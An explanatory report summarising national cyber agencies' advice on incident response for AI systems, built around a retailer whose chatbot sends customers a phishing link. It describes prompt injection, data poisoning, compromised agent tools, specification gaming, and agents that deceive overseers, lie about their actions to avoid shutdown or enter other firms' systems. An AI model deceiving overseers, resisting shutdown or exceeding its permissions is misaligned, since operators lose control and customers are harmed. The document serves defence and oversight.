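# Incident response for AI systems that produce malicious or unexpected outputs: what national cyber security agencies advise

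## What is incident response for an AI system, and who issues guidance on it?

Incident response is the organised work of preparing for, detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from a harmful event in a computer system. When the system contains artificial intelligence, the harmful event can be an output, such as a false answer, a leaked record or an unauthorised action. Since 2023, national cyber security agencies, the government bodies that advise on and coordinate cyber defence, have published advice on securing AI systems, some of which covers what to do when one goes wrong. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have written or co-written much of this advice.

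Suppose a retailer's website has a customer-service assistant that uses a language model to answer questions from the retailer's help pages. A customer complains that when she asked about a refund, the assistant sent her a link to a page that asked for her card number. The page carries the retailer's logo but belongs to somebody else. A member of staff asks the assistant the same question and gets a normal answer at first, but the link appears on the fourth try.

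The retailer is the operator, meaning the organisation that runs an AI system in its own business. Over the next hour it must make a series of decisions, nearly all of them before it knows the cause. It has to judge whether one odd answer counts as an incident. If it does, the retailer can take the assistant offline, which stops it doing more harm but leaves every other customer without help. Or it can keep the assistant running and remove all links, which is less disruptive but relies on a guess that the link is the only problem. Staff have to copy the conversation logs, the model's instructions and the help pages as they stand, because deleting a suspicious page also deletes evidence. They have to find out who else received the link and warn them, as some may be typing in their card numbers at that moment. They also have to phone the vendor, the firm that supplied the assistant, which may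 have changed the model overnight or may be hearing the same complaint from other clients.

How well that hour goes depends mostly on preparation. NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, the 2026 guidelines from Ireland's cyber agency, includes a similar worked example in which a government department builds a chatbot to answer the several hundred thousand public enquiries it handles each year. At launch, the department configures and tests a kill switch for each tier of the system, and it names the staff who may suspend the chatbot or roll it back to an earlier version. Its playbooks, which give step-by-step instructions for likely emergencies, cover strange outputs as well as break-ins. A retailer with the same preparations would spend the hour choosing between options rather than finding out who has the password.

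### The incident response cycle

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body within the Department of Commerce, published a standard routine for such events in 2004, long before chatbots, as Special Publication 800-61. The second revision, from 2012, set out a cycle of four phases that is still the easiest introduction to the subject. The third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced that cycle in April 2025. It ties incident response to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme that sorts an organisation's work on managing cyber risk into six Functions. The table matches the old phases to the new Functions and shows what each phase would mean for the retailer.

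| Phase in the 2012 cycle | What the retailer does | Functions in the 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Lists the assistant's parts, switches on logging, decides who may take it offline, rehearses | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Confirms the complaint, counts the customers who received the link, looks for its source | Detect; Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Blocks the link or the whole assistant, removes whatever produced it, returns to a sound version | Respond, Recover; Identify (Improvement) |
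| Post-incident activity, or lessons learned | Works out why nobody noticed sooner and changes the design and the plan | Identify (Improvement) |

In the new scheme, Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response. Govern, Identify and Protect are ongoing risk management, which also prepares an organisation to respond. "Improvement", a category within Identify, appears in three of the four rows because it covers lessons from every activity as they arise.

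Nelson and colleagues attribute the change to more frequent incidents and longer recoveries. When NIST drew the circle, incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and an organisation usually recovered within a day or two, so a separate team could deal with each one and review it at the end. Recovery can now take weeks or months, so lessons held until the final review come too late to help. If the retailer finds at eleven o'clock that the link came from a help page any supplier can edit, the team that runs its other chatbot needs to know by noon.

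The revision also covers who may shut systems down, which matters in the first hour of an incident. Nelson and colleagues say an incident policy normally states which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down technology; for critical services, that decision may belong to the organisation's leaders. They also want contracts with outside providers to specify what each party may do, including whether a provider may switch off a service on its own initiative. A provider can be the first to see an attack because it can compare events across all its customers.

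The revision no longer attempts detailed instruction. The stated reason is that techniques change so often and differ so much between technologies that it is "no longer feasible to capture and maintain that information" in one document. That is a reasonable decision, but it means that operators have to look elsewhere for steps specific to AI. NIST is considering whether to supply some. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a set of slides from May, Nelson (2026) asked which real incidents would justify new guidance and distinguished three roles that AI can play in an incident. It can be the victim or target, a deceiver that, for instance, writes more convincing phishing messages, or a force multiplier that runs an attack campaign by itself or helps a defender spot one. If an outsider has tampered with the retailer's assistant, it fits the first two roles at once,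 as both the attacker's target and the means of deceiving customers.

### The parts of an AI system and how they fail

The model, which is trained to turn inputs into outputs, is one part of the assistant. The rest of the AI system consists of the operator's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), the help pages, the index used to find relevant passages, the program that connects these parts, and the servers they run on. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the model answers from documents fetched when the user asks a question.

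An AI agent has even more parts, because it plans and takes actions, often without human approval of each step. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six agencies from five countries wrote together in May 2026, lists the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. An agent also holds privileges (permissions to read files, send messages or spend money), and some agents create sub-agents to do part of the job. Problems can start in any of these parts, and responders may need to inspect or disable any of them.

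Attacks on AI systems are often called adversarial machine learning. The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (November 2023) uses the term for the exploitation of basic weaknesses in machine-learning components, including hardware, software, workflows and supply chains. These attacks can worsen a model's predictions, allow unauthorised actions or leak information about the model.

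The most likely cause in the retailer's case is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text into the chat or plant it in something the model will read later, which is called indirect prompt injection. For example, a help page might contain a hidden instruction to give a certain link to people who ask about refunds. That would also explain why the link appears only sometimes, since the software would include it only after fetching that page. *Careful adoption* gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. NCSC-IE adds that a model processes everything in an uploaded file, including metadata, tracked changes and hidden text, most of which a human reader never sees.

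In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data that a model is trained on or consults. If the retailer had adapted its model by training it on last year's chats, and somebody had planted the link in those chats, the pattern would be stored in the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Deleting a help page would not remove it. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) warns that people are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore calls on developers, the organisations that build or adapt models and AI systems, to record where public training data came from, including the web address and date for any page they copied. Years later, that record may be the only way to tell whether a poisoning attack that someone else reports also affected their model.

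Adversarial inputs are inputs an attacker has crafted to make a model misjudge them. They matter most where a model is used for security. If the retailer screens outgoing answers with a classifier that detects scam addresses, a fraudster may find a way to spell an address that the classifier labels harmless.

Model theft is easy to miss because it produces no strange output. A thief can copy the weights from a server, or query the model in bulk and reconstruct its behaviour from the answers, which is partly why the UK Code suggests limiting the rate of access. Related techniques target the training data. Model inversion infers sensitive information about that data from a model's outputs, and membership inference tests whether a particular record was in it.

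The last route is a supply-chain compromise, which begins in a component that the operator or developer took from outside, such as a downloaded model, dataset, software library or tool. The NCSC and its partners advise developers to treat a third-party model as untrusted code, since loading one can let an attacker run programs on the machine. *Careful adoption* describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts, and the audit logs look legitimate, because a trusted agent carried out each action. Security specialists call this pattern a confused deputy.

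Other failures, such as hallucination, can occur without an attacker. A model hallucinates when it produces fluent but false output. For example, it can make up a plausible web address that doesn't exist, which a fraudster can then register to trap people who follow the link. The agencies warn that in a system of several agents, one agent can pass a hallucination to the next as fact.

Drift is an unintended change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour. NCSC-IE distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs no longer resemble the training data, from concept drift, in which the right answer to the same input has changed. For example, a retailer will see data drift when it introduces new products and concept drift when it rewrites its returns policy.

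Specification gaming means reaching the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors give the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart. They also warn that some AI systems have shown strategic deception, and that an agent may misrepresent what it has done to avoid being shut down. Responders who ask an agent what happened may therefore get a false account.

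Prompt injection, poisoning, a compromised tool or a hallucination could each have led the system to show the customer that link. The retailer cannot identify the cause from the link alone, and the remedies differ.

### Who publishes the advice

Agencies write much of the guidance jointly. The 2023 *Guidelines* carry the names of bodies from 18 countries, including Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the French cyber security agency (ANSSI), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. The *Guidelines* are mainly for firms that provide AI systems, including those that build on someone else's model.

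Two documents from 2024 address organisations that use AI systems. The Australian agency and its partners published *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* in January, and the US National Security Agency and its partners published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April, for organisations that host systems developed by others. *Careful adoption*, again co-authored by the Canadian centre, extended the series to agents in 2026 and advises organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Singapore's agency published its own *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024, which includes case studies on risk assessment and which NCSC-IE recommends to Irish public bodies.

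A UK ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, wrote the UK Code of Practice, although the Code often appears in lists of agency documents. It builds on the NCSC's 2023 *Guidelines* and has 13 principles. Many of its provisions use the word "shall" to mark a requirement, but the Code is voluntary, so these requirements apply only to those who have decided to follow it.

The ministry always meant the text to become an international standard. In April 2025, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned it into a technical specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). A full European standard, EN 304 223, followed. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British technology trade association techUK, dates the standard's release to December 2025 and lists the 2023 *Guidelines* and the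 UK Code as its foundations. ETSI (2026) announced it on 14 January. NCSC-IE then adapted the ETSI standard for Irish public bodies. Because the later texts drew on the earlier ones, agreement among these four is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent sources would be.

Only two of the AI documents are mainly about incidents. The *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025, covers voluntary sharing of information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The JCDC (Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative) is CISA's partnership with industry and other governments. The other document is the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), where AI-IRS stands for AI Incident Response System.

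The Japan AI Safety Institute is not a cyber agency. Japan set it up in February 2024, after the Hiroshima AI Process, an international agreement on AI policy (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). NISC, the country's cyber security centre at the time, was a separate body and co-published the 2023 *Guidelines*. The institute's *Release of the AI Incident Response Approach Book* calls AI-IRS a "conceptual framework". The framework is based on the premise that AI incidents will happen, and it emphasises controls that detect them early and limit the damage.

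The most recent advice is an interim blog post on agents, which the UK's NCSC published on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models had acted without authorisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the post covers isolation, narrow credentials, human oversight and the means to halt an agent at once, and formal guidance will eventually replace it. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, says the post is intended for designers and operators in organisations of all sizes, including public bodies. The NCSC had already widened its idea of an incident that spring, when its summary of the joint guidance asked for response plans that cover agent failures, misuse and loss of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

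| Date | Document | Publisher | Main audience | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for secure AI system development* | NCSC, CISA and partners | Providers of AI systems | Advisory |
| January 2024 | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Organisations that use AI systems | Advisory |
| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | US National Security Agency and partners | Organisations that host AI systems built by others | Advisory |
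| October 2024 | *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Owners of AI systems | Advisory |
| January 2025 | *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* | CISA | Members of the JCDC partnership | Voluntary |
| 31 January 2025 | *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* | UK government (science ministry) | Developers, operators, holders of data | Voluntary |
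| April and December 2025 | TS 104 223, then EN 304 223 | ETSI | Developers, operators, holders of data | Technical specification, then European standard; voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it |
| 9 January 2026 | *AI-IRS Approach Book* | Japan AI Safety Institute | The whole AI supply chain | Conceptual framework |
| May 2026 | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies | Government, critical infrastructure, industry | Advisory |
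| 2026 | *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* | NCSC-IE | Irish public bodies | Advisory |
| 20 August 2026 | Interim advice on AI agents | NCSC | Designers and operators of agent systems | Interim, until formal guidance replaces it |

None of these documents binds a private company by itself, and NIST's general guide is also voluntary for private organisations. The legal duties that follow an incident come from legislation; for Irish public bodies, NCSC-IE names the EU's AI Act, its data protection regulation (GDPR) and its cyber security directive (NIS2). Voluntary advice can still become binding through a contract. NCSC-IE prompts public bodies to check that every agreement with an AI supplier sets out security controls and a timetable for reporting incidents, which the supplier must follow once it signs.

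## When does a bad output count as a security incident?

A supplier that has promised to report incidents still has to decide whether a given bad output counts as one. Three official definitions are available, and they often conflict. CISA published the oldest in the JCDC playbook in January 2025. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own in January 2026, and NIST proposed a pair of categories in May 2026.

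### Three definitions

CISA's working definition covers any occurrence that "actually or imminently" endangers an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". The definition also covers danger to other systems that the AI system enables or creates, and to information stored on any of these systems.

The word "imminently" means that near misses also count as incidents. If the retailer had found a hidden instruction in a help page before anyone asked about refunds, that would still have been an incident, even though no customer had received the link.

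The phrase "without lawful authority" means that an act is not an incident if the person had the right to do it. For example, an administrator who takes the assistant offline for maintenance makes it unavailable, but is authorized to do so. The phrase fits less well when no person acted. If a fault in the model garbles a customer's record, it is hard to say whose authority was missing.

Confidentiality means that only the right people can see information. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the information or the system, and availability means that the system works when people need it. Accuracy is not one of these properties, so wrong refund advice from a poor model doesn't breach any of them. The definition also covers harm to systems and information rather than to people. If a customer loses money by typing her card number into a fraudster's page, the event counts as a security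 incident because somebody tampered with the assistant, not because of her loss.

For the same reason, the definition covers only some of the roles AI can play in an incident. Nelson includes cases where AI is the victim or target, but excludes those where it is the deceiver. For example, a phishing email that a chatbot wrote is part of an ordinary cyber attack, but it is not an AI cybersecurity incident.

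CISA's wording closely follows a US statute, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). Under FISMA, an incident also includes a violation, or imminent threat of violation, of law, security policies or acceptable-use policies. The playbook's definition omits this part, which would have helped with AI agents because they can break an operator's rules without any outsider's involvement.

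The JCDC playbook also excludes AI safety, fairness and ethics in a disclaimer. It therefore doesn't cover a lending model that discriminates or a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, unless somebody has also compromised the system.

NIST's proposal, set out in workshop slides titled *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), divides incidents into "AI under attack" and "misuse or malfunction". The first category, AI cybersecurity incidents, follows CISA's definition and includes prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. The second, AI-induced incidents, covers harm caused by the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. Misuse includes getting a model's help to make a bioweapon. Malfunction includes hallucination, specification gaming and sycophancy, where a model's tendency to agree with its user can encourage delusions or self-harm.

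As Raunak and Cihon summarise them, the two categories leave a gap. They describe AI under attack as "adversarial compromise" of an AI system's security, and AI-induced incidents as harm from anything other than a security compromise. Suppose the retailer's staff connect the assistant to the payroll folder by mistake, and it starts quoting salaries to customers. Security has failed but there is no adversary, so the leak fits neither description. CISA's full definition, which does not mention an adversary, probably covers it.

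An attack counts as an incident as soon as danger is imminent, whereas an AI-induced incident requires harm that has already happened. If a chatbot recommends a lethal dose and the user ignores it, the event would not count under this wording. NIST may also cover only certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety, which would exclude many everyday failures.

Under the Japanese definition, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system "deviates from ethical norms or safety standards in unexpected ways", to a degree that society or an organisation will not tolerate. The definition does not require an attacker, a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability, or proof of harm.

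The operator has to interpret each part of that definition, starting with which norms and standards apply. "Unexpected" is hard to apply to known faults. If a firm expects its model to hallucinate in two answers out of a hundred, the next hallucination is hardly unexpected. Risk tolerance is useful only if the organisation has written it down, and society's tolerance may be lower than the firm's. The definition also misses model theft, because a stolen model goes on behaving normally. The AI Safety Institute covers that gap with a separate definition of a cybersecurity incident, which it takes from FISMA and which includes policy violations.

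### Six test cases

The table applies the wording of each definition to six events.

| Case | CISA (January 2025) | NIST's categories (May 2026) | Japan's "AI incident" (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research tool invents a court ruling and a lawyer cites it | No: the tool is wrong but secure | AI-induced, if it causes harm | Probably, though hallucination is a familiar fault |
| A chatbot leaks customer records after prompt injection | Yes | AI cybersecurity incident | Yes |
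| A fraud detector slowly loses accuracy | No if the cause is drift; yes if it is data poisoning | Drift: AI-induced, if it causes harm. Poisoning: AI cybersecurity incident | Only when the errors exceed someone's risk tolerance |
| An agent deletes firewall logs because an insider asks it to | Probably, if the insider had no right to order it | Unclear: could be misuse or an attack | Yes if the agent should have refused; otherwise doubtful |
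| A chatbot encourages a user to harm himself | No, and the disclaimer excludes it | AI-induced | Yes |
| An agent enters another firm's system with no attacker directing it | Unclear: the other firm's system may fall outside the definition | AI-induced, as a malfunction | Yes |

Only the leaked records get a plain yes from everyone. There the security team takes charge and can follow much of its existing plan.

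The chatbot that encourages self-harm needs responders other than security analysts, who aren't hired to read the conversation, judge whether the user is in danger and try to reach them. If the operator bases its incident plan only on CISA's definition, the complaint may sit in a customer-service queue. The invented ruling is less urgent but raises a similar problem. The law firm has to correct its court filing, and the tool's vendor may treat the error as an ordinary quality defect.

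Whether the fraud detector's bad outputs count as a security incident depends on their cause, which nobody knows at the start. Data scientists will suspect that customers' spending has changed, while a security analyst will wonder whether a criminal has fed the detector false examples. Under CISA's definition, the security team has a reason to stay out until somebody finds evidence of poisoning, and the data scientists may not know what such evidence looks like. Japan's definition avoids this problem but makes it hard to say when an incident began. If accuracy falls by half a point a month, the incident begins when accuracy crosses the operator's written threshold, and many operators will not have written one.

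In the insider's case, the agent is working and nobody has broken into it. The insider may even have permission to use it. Whether he had "lawful authority" depends on whether that permission covered destroying logs, and CISA's definition covers the logs only if the firewall counts as part of the AI system or as something it enables. A test from Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, would settle many such cases. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) treats misuse as a security incident where the user has got past a guardrail. If the operator had forbidden the agent to delete logs and the insider persuaded it to do so anyway, he got past a guardrail. If there was no such rule, he misused a tool that worked as its owners had set it up. The security team should investigate him in both cases.

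The largest gap appears when an AI agent enters another company's system, which happened repeatedly in 2026. That company sees an intruder and starts its normal cyber response. The agent's operator finds no attacker and no breach of its own systems, so it may log a malfunction and tell its engineers. The two companies could spend days investigating the same event under different names.

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have since defined this case as an "SI control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026). SI stands for super intelligence, the US administration's name for AI. In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take, and these actions compromise the rules, controls or security measures that limit its task or maintain human oversight. The rules may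 be implicit. The definition doesn't require harm or a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it restores something like the part of FISMA's definition that covers policy violations.

This definition would cover the agent that strayed into another firm's system, but not the insider's agent, which followed someone's instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say they may also suit those that deploy them. CISA has therefore endorsed two definitions with different scopes, and an operator that relies only on the 2025 playbook will miss the newer one. NIST has moved in the same direction. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the workshop's findings in November, listed "unintended actions" alongside misuse and malfunction.

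### How many incidents involve an attacker?

The choice of definition matters because most bad outputs appear to happen without an attack. The best-known figure comes from a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents by In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, and the law firm BNH.AI. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of these incidents were unintentional, meaning that no attacker was involved, which leaves about eight attacks in 33 years.

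The figure deserves less weight than it usually gets. All 169 incidents came from public media, and journalists are far more likely to hear about a wrongful arrest than a stolen model. A company that discovers poisoned training data has little reason to publicise it. The incidents also date from 1988 to 2021, before the public release of ChatGPT and the spread of agents, so the sample provides almost no evidence about prompt injection, now an obvious way to attack a chatbot.

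Newer counts classify a far larger share of incidents as intentional. The AI Incident Database displays machine-made classifications for 988 incidents, with 416 (42%) labelled intentional, 560 unintentional and 12 neither. The MIT AI Risk Repository puts the intentional share at about half, based on a separate automated classification of the same database's reports by Arcola AI.

In-Q-Tel's 5% and the database's half measure different things, so they do not show that the share of incidents that are attacks on AI systems has risen. In-Q-Tel counted attackers, whereas the database labels an incident intentional if the harm was an expected result of pursuing some goal. That includes fraud committed with a fake video made by an AI tool that works perfectly. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the systems involved are most often used to generate deepfake videos, and fraud, scams and manipulation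 dominate the incidents with malicious actors. Most of these are not AI cybersecurity incidents under CISA's definition. The database's privacy and security category, which includes accidental leaks as well as attacks, contains only 76 of the 988 incidents.

A smaller study, Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), separates attacks from misuse. It links 89 of 200 incidents, randomly sampled from the same database, to AI failures such as errors, malfunctions and bias. Most incidents in the sample involved no intent to harm. In 48 others, someone intended harm, but Hoffmann could not tell whether they had misused an ordinary model or used one built to cause harm. Most of the attacks on AI systems in the database took place in experiments and harmed nobody. Attackers who did cause harm often used prompt injection to get round a model's safeguards.

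These sources share a weakness because the database depends on press coverage and voluntary submissions. Hoffmann warns that it over-represents whatever attracts attention, and Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, notes that most harm from AI goes unreported. An operator cannot use counts of public reports to work out how likely it is that a strange output came from an attacker. The counts do show that a plan covering only attacks would leave out most of the publicly recorded harm.

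### Should the definition be narrow or broad?

The argument for a narrow definition rests mainly on what cyber agencies are set up to do. A cyber agency has a mandate to deal with attacks, staff who know how, and partners used to sharing technical details, but it has no comparable mandate to decide whether a chatbot's advice was ethical. The playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to give legal protection to firms that share information. Congress wrote that law for cyber threats, so a firm that told CISA about its chatbot's bad advice could not count on the same protection.

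A written account of harm is useful to people who want to sue. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames the risk of lawsuits for companies' failure to share incident data, and points to a jury's decision in March 2026 to hold Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. Governments, by contrast, have coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities for decades, and few people object. McGregor therefore advises governments to start by collecting reports of AI security incidents, label the data as such, and widen the scope once they have the capacity. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, warns against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis.

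All of this concerns what a firm should tell the authorities and is a poor guide to what it should respond to. McGregor urges companies to collect incidents of every kind internally, with lawyers helping to turn them into engineering requirements.

The argument for a broad definition is that responders know little at the beginning, and they cannot apply a definition that depends on the cause until they have found it. Brennen estimates that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) gives some of the reasons. A system's visible behaviour reveals little about its cause, and the fault may have entered at any of several points, such as a data update, a round of retraining or even the response to an earlier incident.

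Japan's AI Safety Institute observes that many AI incidents first appear to be ordinary cyber incidents, and that only later analysis points to the AI. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, a manufacturer's planning agent reads an outside report that contains a hidden instruction, and orders a shipment that nobody authorised. The warehouse line starts up in the middle of the night, and the goods have gone by the time staff notice. The model's developer says the model is normal, and the provider says the command was unexpected. At that stage the manufacturer has lost the shipment but cannot tell whether an attack or a malfunction caused the loss.

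What looks like a failure of AI safety can also turn out to be an attack. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages on Twitter after users deliberately fed it the material. McGregor reasonably classifies the case as a security problem rather than a safety one.

A definition broad enough to open a case for every hallucination will overwhelm the security team, and people will soon stop reporting. Including "ethical norms" also invites arguments that nobody can settle in the first hour. The sensible compromise is to use a broad definition to decide what to look at and a narrow one to decide what to report to a cyber agency. US lawmakers seem to want both security and safety incidents recorded. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill that would have NIST set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. A June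 draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would have industry, academics and agencies agree common definitions for AI security incidents and AI safety incidents.

### Triage before diagnosis

Triage means deciding how urgent a case is and who should handle it. Responders have to triage an unexpected output before they classify it, because it can cause damage while they are still diagnosing it.

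If the retailer's assistant hallucinated the bad link and a fraudster later registered the address, nobody attacked the AI system, so CISA's definition probably excludes the event. But the retailer does the same work in the first hour whatever the cause.

A security analyst should look early at any output that could plausibly be an attacker's work, even though most such outputs will probably turn out not to be attacks. If staff mistake an attack for a glitch, they may rewrite the prompt, delete the odd help page and restart the assistant, which destroys evidence and leaves the attacker free to try again. If they mistake a glitch for an attack, they lose only some hours of service and some of the security team's time.

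The urgency of a case should depend on its possible effects. A case where a chatbot invents one shop's opening hours can wait until after the weekend, but one where it gives out a payment link needs attention sooner. Responders should give top priority to cases involving an agent that can move money or delete files, whatever the suspected cause. Responders can usually establish within minutes what the system has access to, whether the behaviour is continuing and whether anybody is in danger.

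Brennen recommends that an organisation settle much of this before launch. Its incident policy should include guidance on triage, a procedure for reproducing and verifying a reported output, and advice on when to keep watching a system and when to step in. Every AI system should also have a short-term containment plan for the weeks when nobody knows the cause. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a few failed attempts to reproduce an output don't show that the report was wrong. The retailer's employee saw the link only on the fourth try.

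The first label on a case should therefore be provisional, and a named person should be responsible for revising it. If the retailer later finds that the model made up the address, the security team can hand the case to the engineers, but customers who typed in their card numbers will still need to call their banks.

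## Is ordinary incident response enough for machine-learning components?

The retailer's security team almost certainly already has an incident plan for stolen passwords and infected laptops. The plan lists whom to call, who is allowed to disconnect a server and which backups to restore from. The team has to decide whether that plan is enough for an assistant that gives out a bad link only some of the time. Official advice differs on this, though less than the documents' titles suggest.

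### The case for one framework

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies tell organisations to handle AI security within the cyber security frameworks they already use. Their main reason is that AI systems, like other IT systems, run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and exchange data with other services, so they face many of the same threats. For example, someone who steals an administrator's password can rewrite the retailer's system prompt without knowing anything about machine learning.

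The agencies also argue that the distinction between AI risks and other risks is disappearing as organisations build AI into more of their work. A team with separate plans for AI and other incidents has to decide which one applies before it can start, and in the first hour it often can't. Existing frameworks also include proven principles, such as defence in depth (overlapping safeguards, so that one failure is not fatal) and tight control of privileges. The agencies think these matter even more for agents, whose autonomy can amplify an ordinary weakness. The procurement agent in their example had far more access than it needed, a long-standing security mistake that tight control of privileges is meant to prevent.

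The practices for highly capable agents that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 lend this argument some support. Of the ten measures listed under technical controls, eight refer to numbered outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and a ninth refers to SP 800-61, NIST's incident response guide. The remaining measure, giving the agent clear instructions about the scope and limits of its task, has no such reference.

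However, a measure can match an existing outcome without the difficult part being addressed. The measure on blocking or terminating an agent refers to outcome RS.MI-01, which is essentially an instruction to contain incidents. That applies to an agent as much as to a laptop, and it doesn't help anyone decide which part of the agent to stop.

### What the agencies say about response

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners make only two direct recommendations about incident response, and they don't give a procedure for either. In a list on threat modelling, they recommend developing and testing procedures to detect, contain and recover from "agent compromise". In an appendix on what to do before adopting agents, they recommend preparing incident response plans and teams and testing them regularly.

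Other headings also contain useful material. The list on resilience includes a way to return an agent to an earlier, known-good version. The list on third-party components includes rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A chapter on future risks recommends Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), an investigation method that looks for causes in the interactions between components, people and controls instead of in a single broken part. An operator would have to combine these measures into a plan, preferably well before an incident.

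"Agent compromise" is also a narrow phrase, since it normally means that an attacker has gained access. It leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as hallucination and specification gaming, which the same agencies warn about. An operator who followed the recommendation literally would have rehearsed only for a hijacked agent.

Some of the agencies' own observations suggest that an ordinary plan will need substantial changes. They accept that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical, because of randomness in the model or differences in its context and environment. They warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that tools may act outside the part of the system the operator is watching. They add that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents. The agencies call for AI-specific practices alongside the established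 ones, but they leave readers to work out most of the changes to the plan.

### Japan's analysis of the gaps

The Japan AI Safety Institute tries to identify those changes. Its AI-IRS framework starts by comparing AI systems with the information systems that SP 800-61 covers, and identifies two areas where ordinary incident response is not enough.

One is the search for a cause. Microsoft describes the traditional practice as replaying the incident, tracing it to a defect, patching the defect and showing that the same input no longer does any harm. Because a model's answers vary, one harmless answer after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. If the retailer's assistant gives the bad link a quarter of the time and each try is independent, it would still give ten clean answers in a row about one time in eighteen without any repair. If the link appeared only once in a hundred tries,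 the retailer would need nearly 290 clean answers to be equally sure. Turning down the model's randomness helps only if staff can also recreate the input the model had at the time, and some of that may come from other companies' services.

Ordinary plans also fall short on containment. Under such a plan, responders isolate a device, a server, an account or a section of the network, which works because those parts stay much the same from day to day. In an AI system, the problem may come from one document in an index or a tool that an agent began using that morning. If responders cannot cut off that one piece, they have to switch off the whole system. The institute worries that operators will shut down whole systems needlessly and then lose confidence in AI altogether.

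Both points are sound, but the institute overstates the case when it describes AI as updating itself while it runs. The weights of most deployed language models stay the same from one conversation to the next, although the documents, stored memories and user messages they receive change, and the vendor may replace the model with a new version. In the slide set *AI-IRS*, the institute's chief researcher, Nimura (2026), more accurately says that behaviour takes shape in operation, through contact with real users, data, tools and outside systems. Dependence on these conditions is enough to make an incident hard to reproduce.

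The comparison with NIST is also out of date. The Japan AI Safety Institute cites the 2025 revision of SP 800-61 but describes the four-stage cycle from the 2012 version, which the revision replaced. The mistake hardly affects the two gaps, because responders still have to detect and contain incidents under the new scheme. But it weakens the complaint that existing response is too fixed, since NIST revised the guide partly so that organisations would learn and adapt during an incident.

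The institute's emphasis on detection has some theoretical support. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and supports securing AI systems through continuous monitoring and updating.

### Observability and controllability

AI-IRS measures an AI system's readiness on two axes. Observability, which corresponds to detection and analysis, is how well responders can see what the system did, why it did it, and what data passed through it. Controllability, which corresponds to containment, eradication and recovery, is how finely they can stop or change parts of the system while it runs. The Japan AI Safety Institute combines the two into four quadrants, which the table applies to the retailer's assistant.

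| | Responders cannot control the parts | Responders can control the parts |
|---|---|---|
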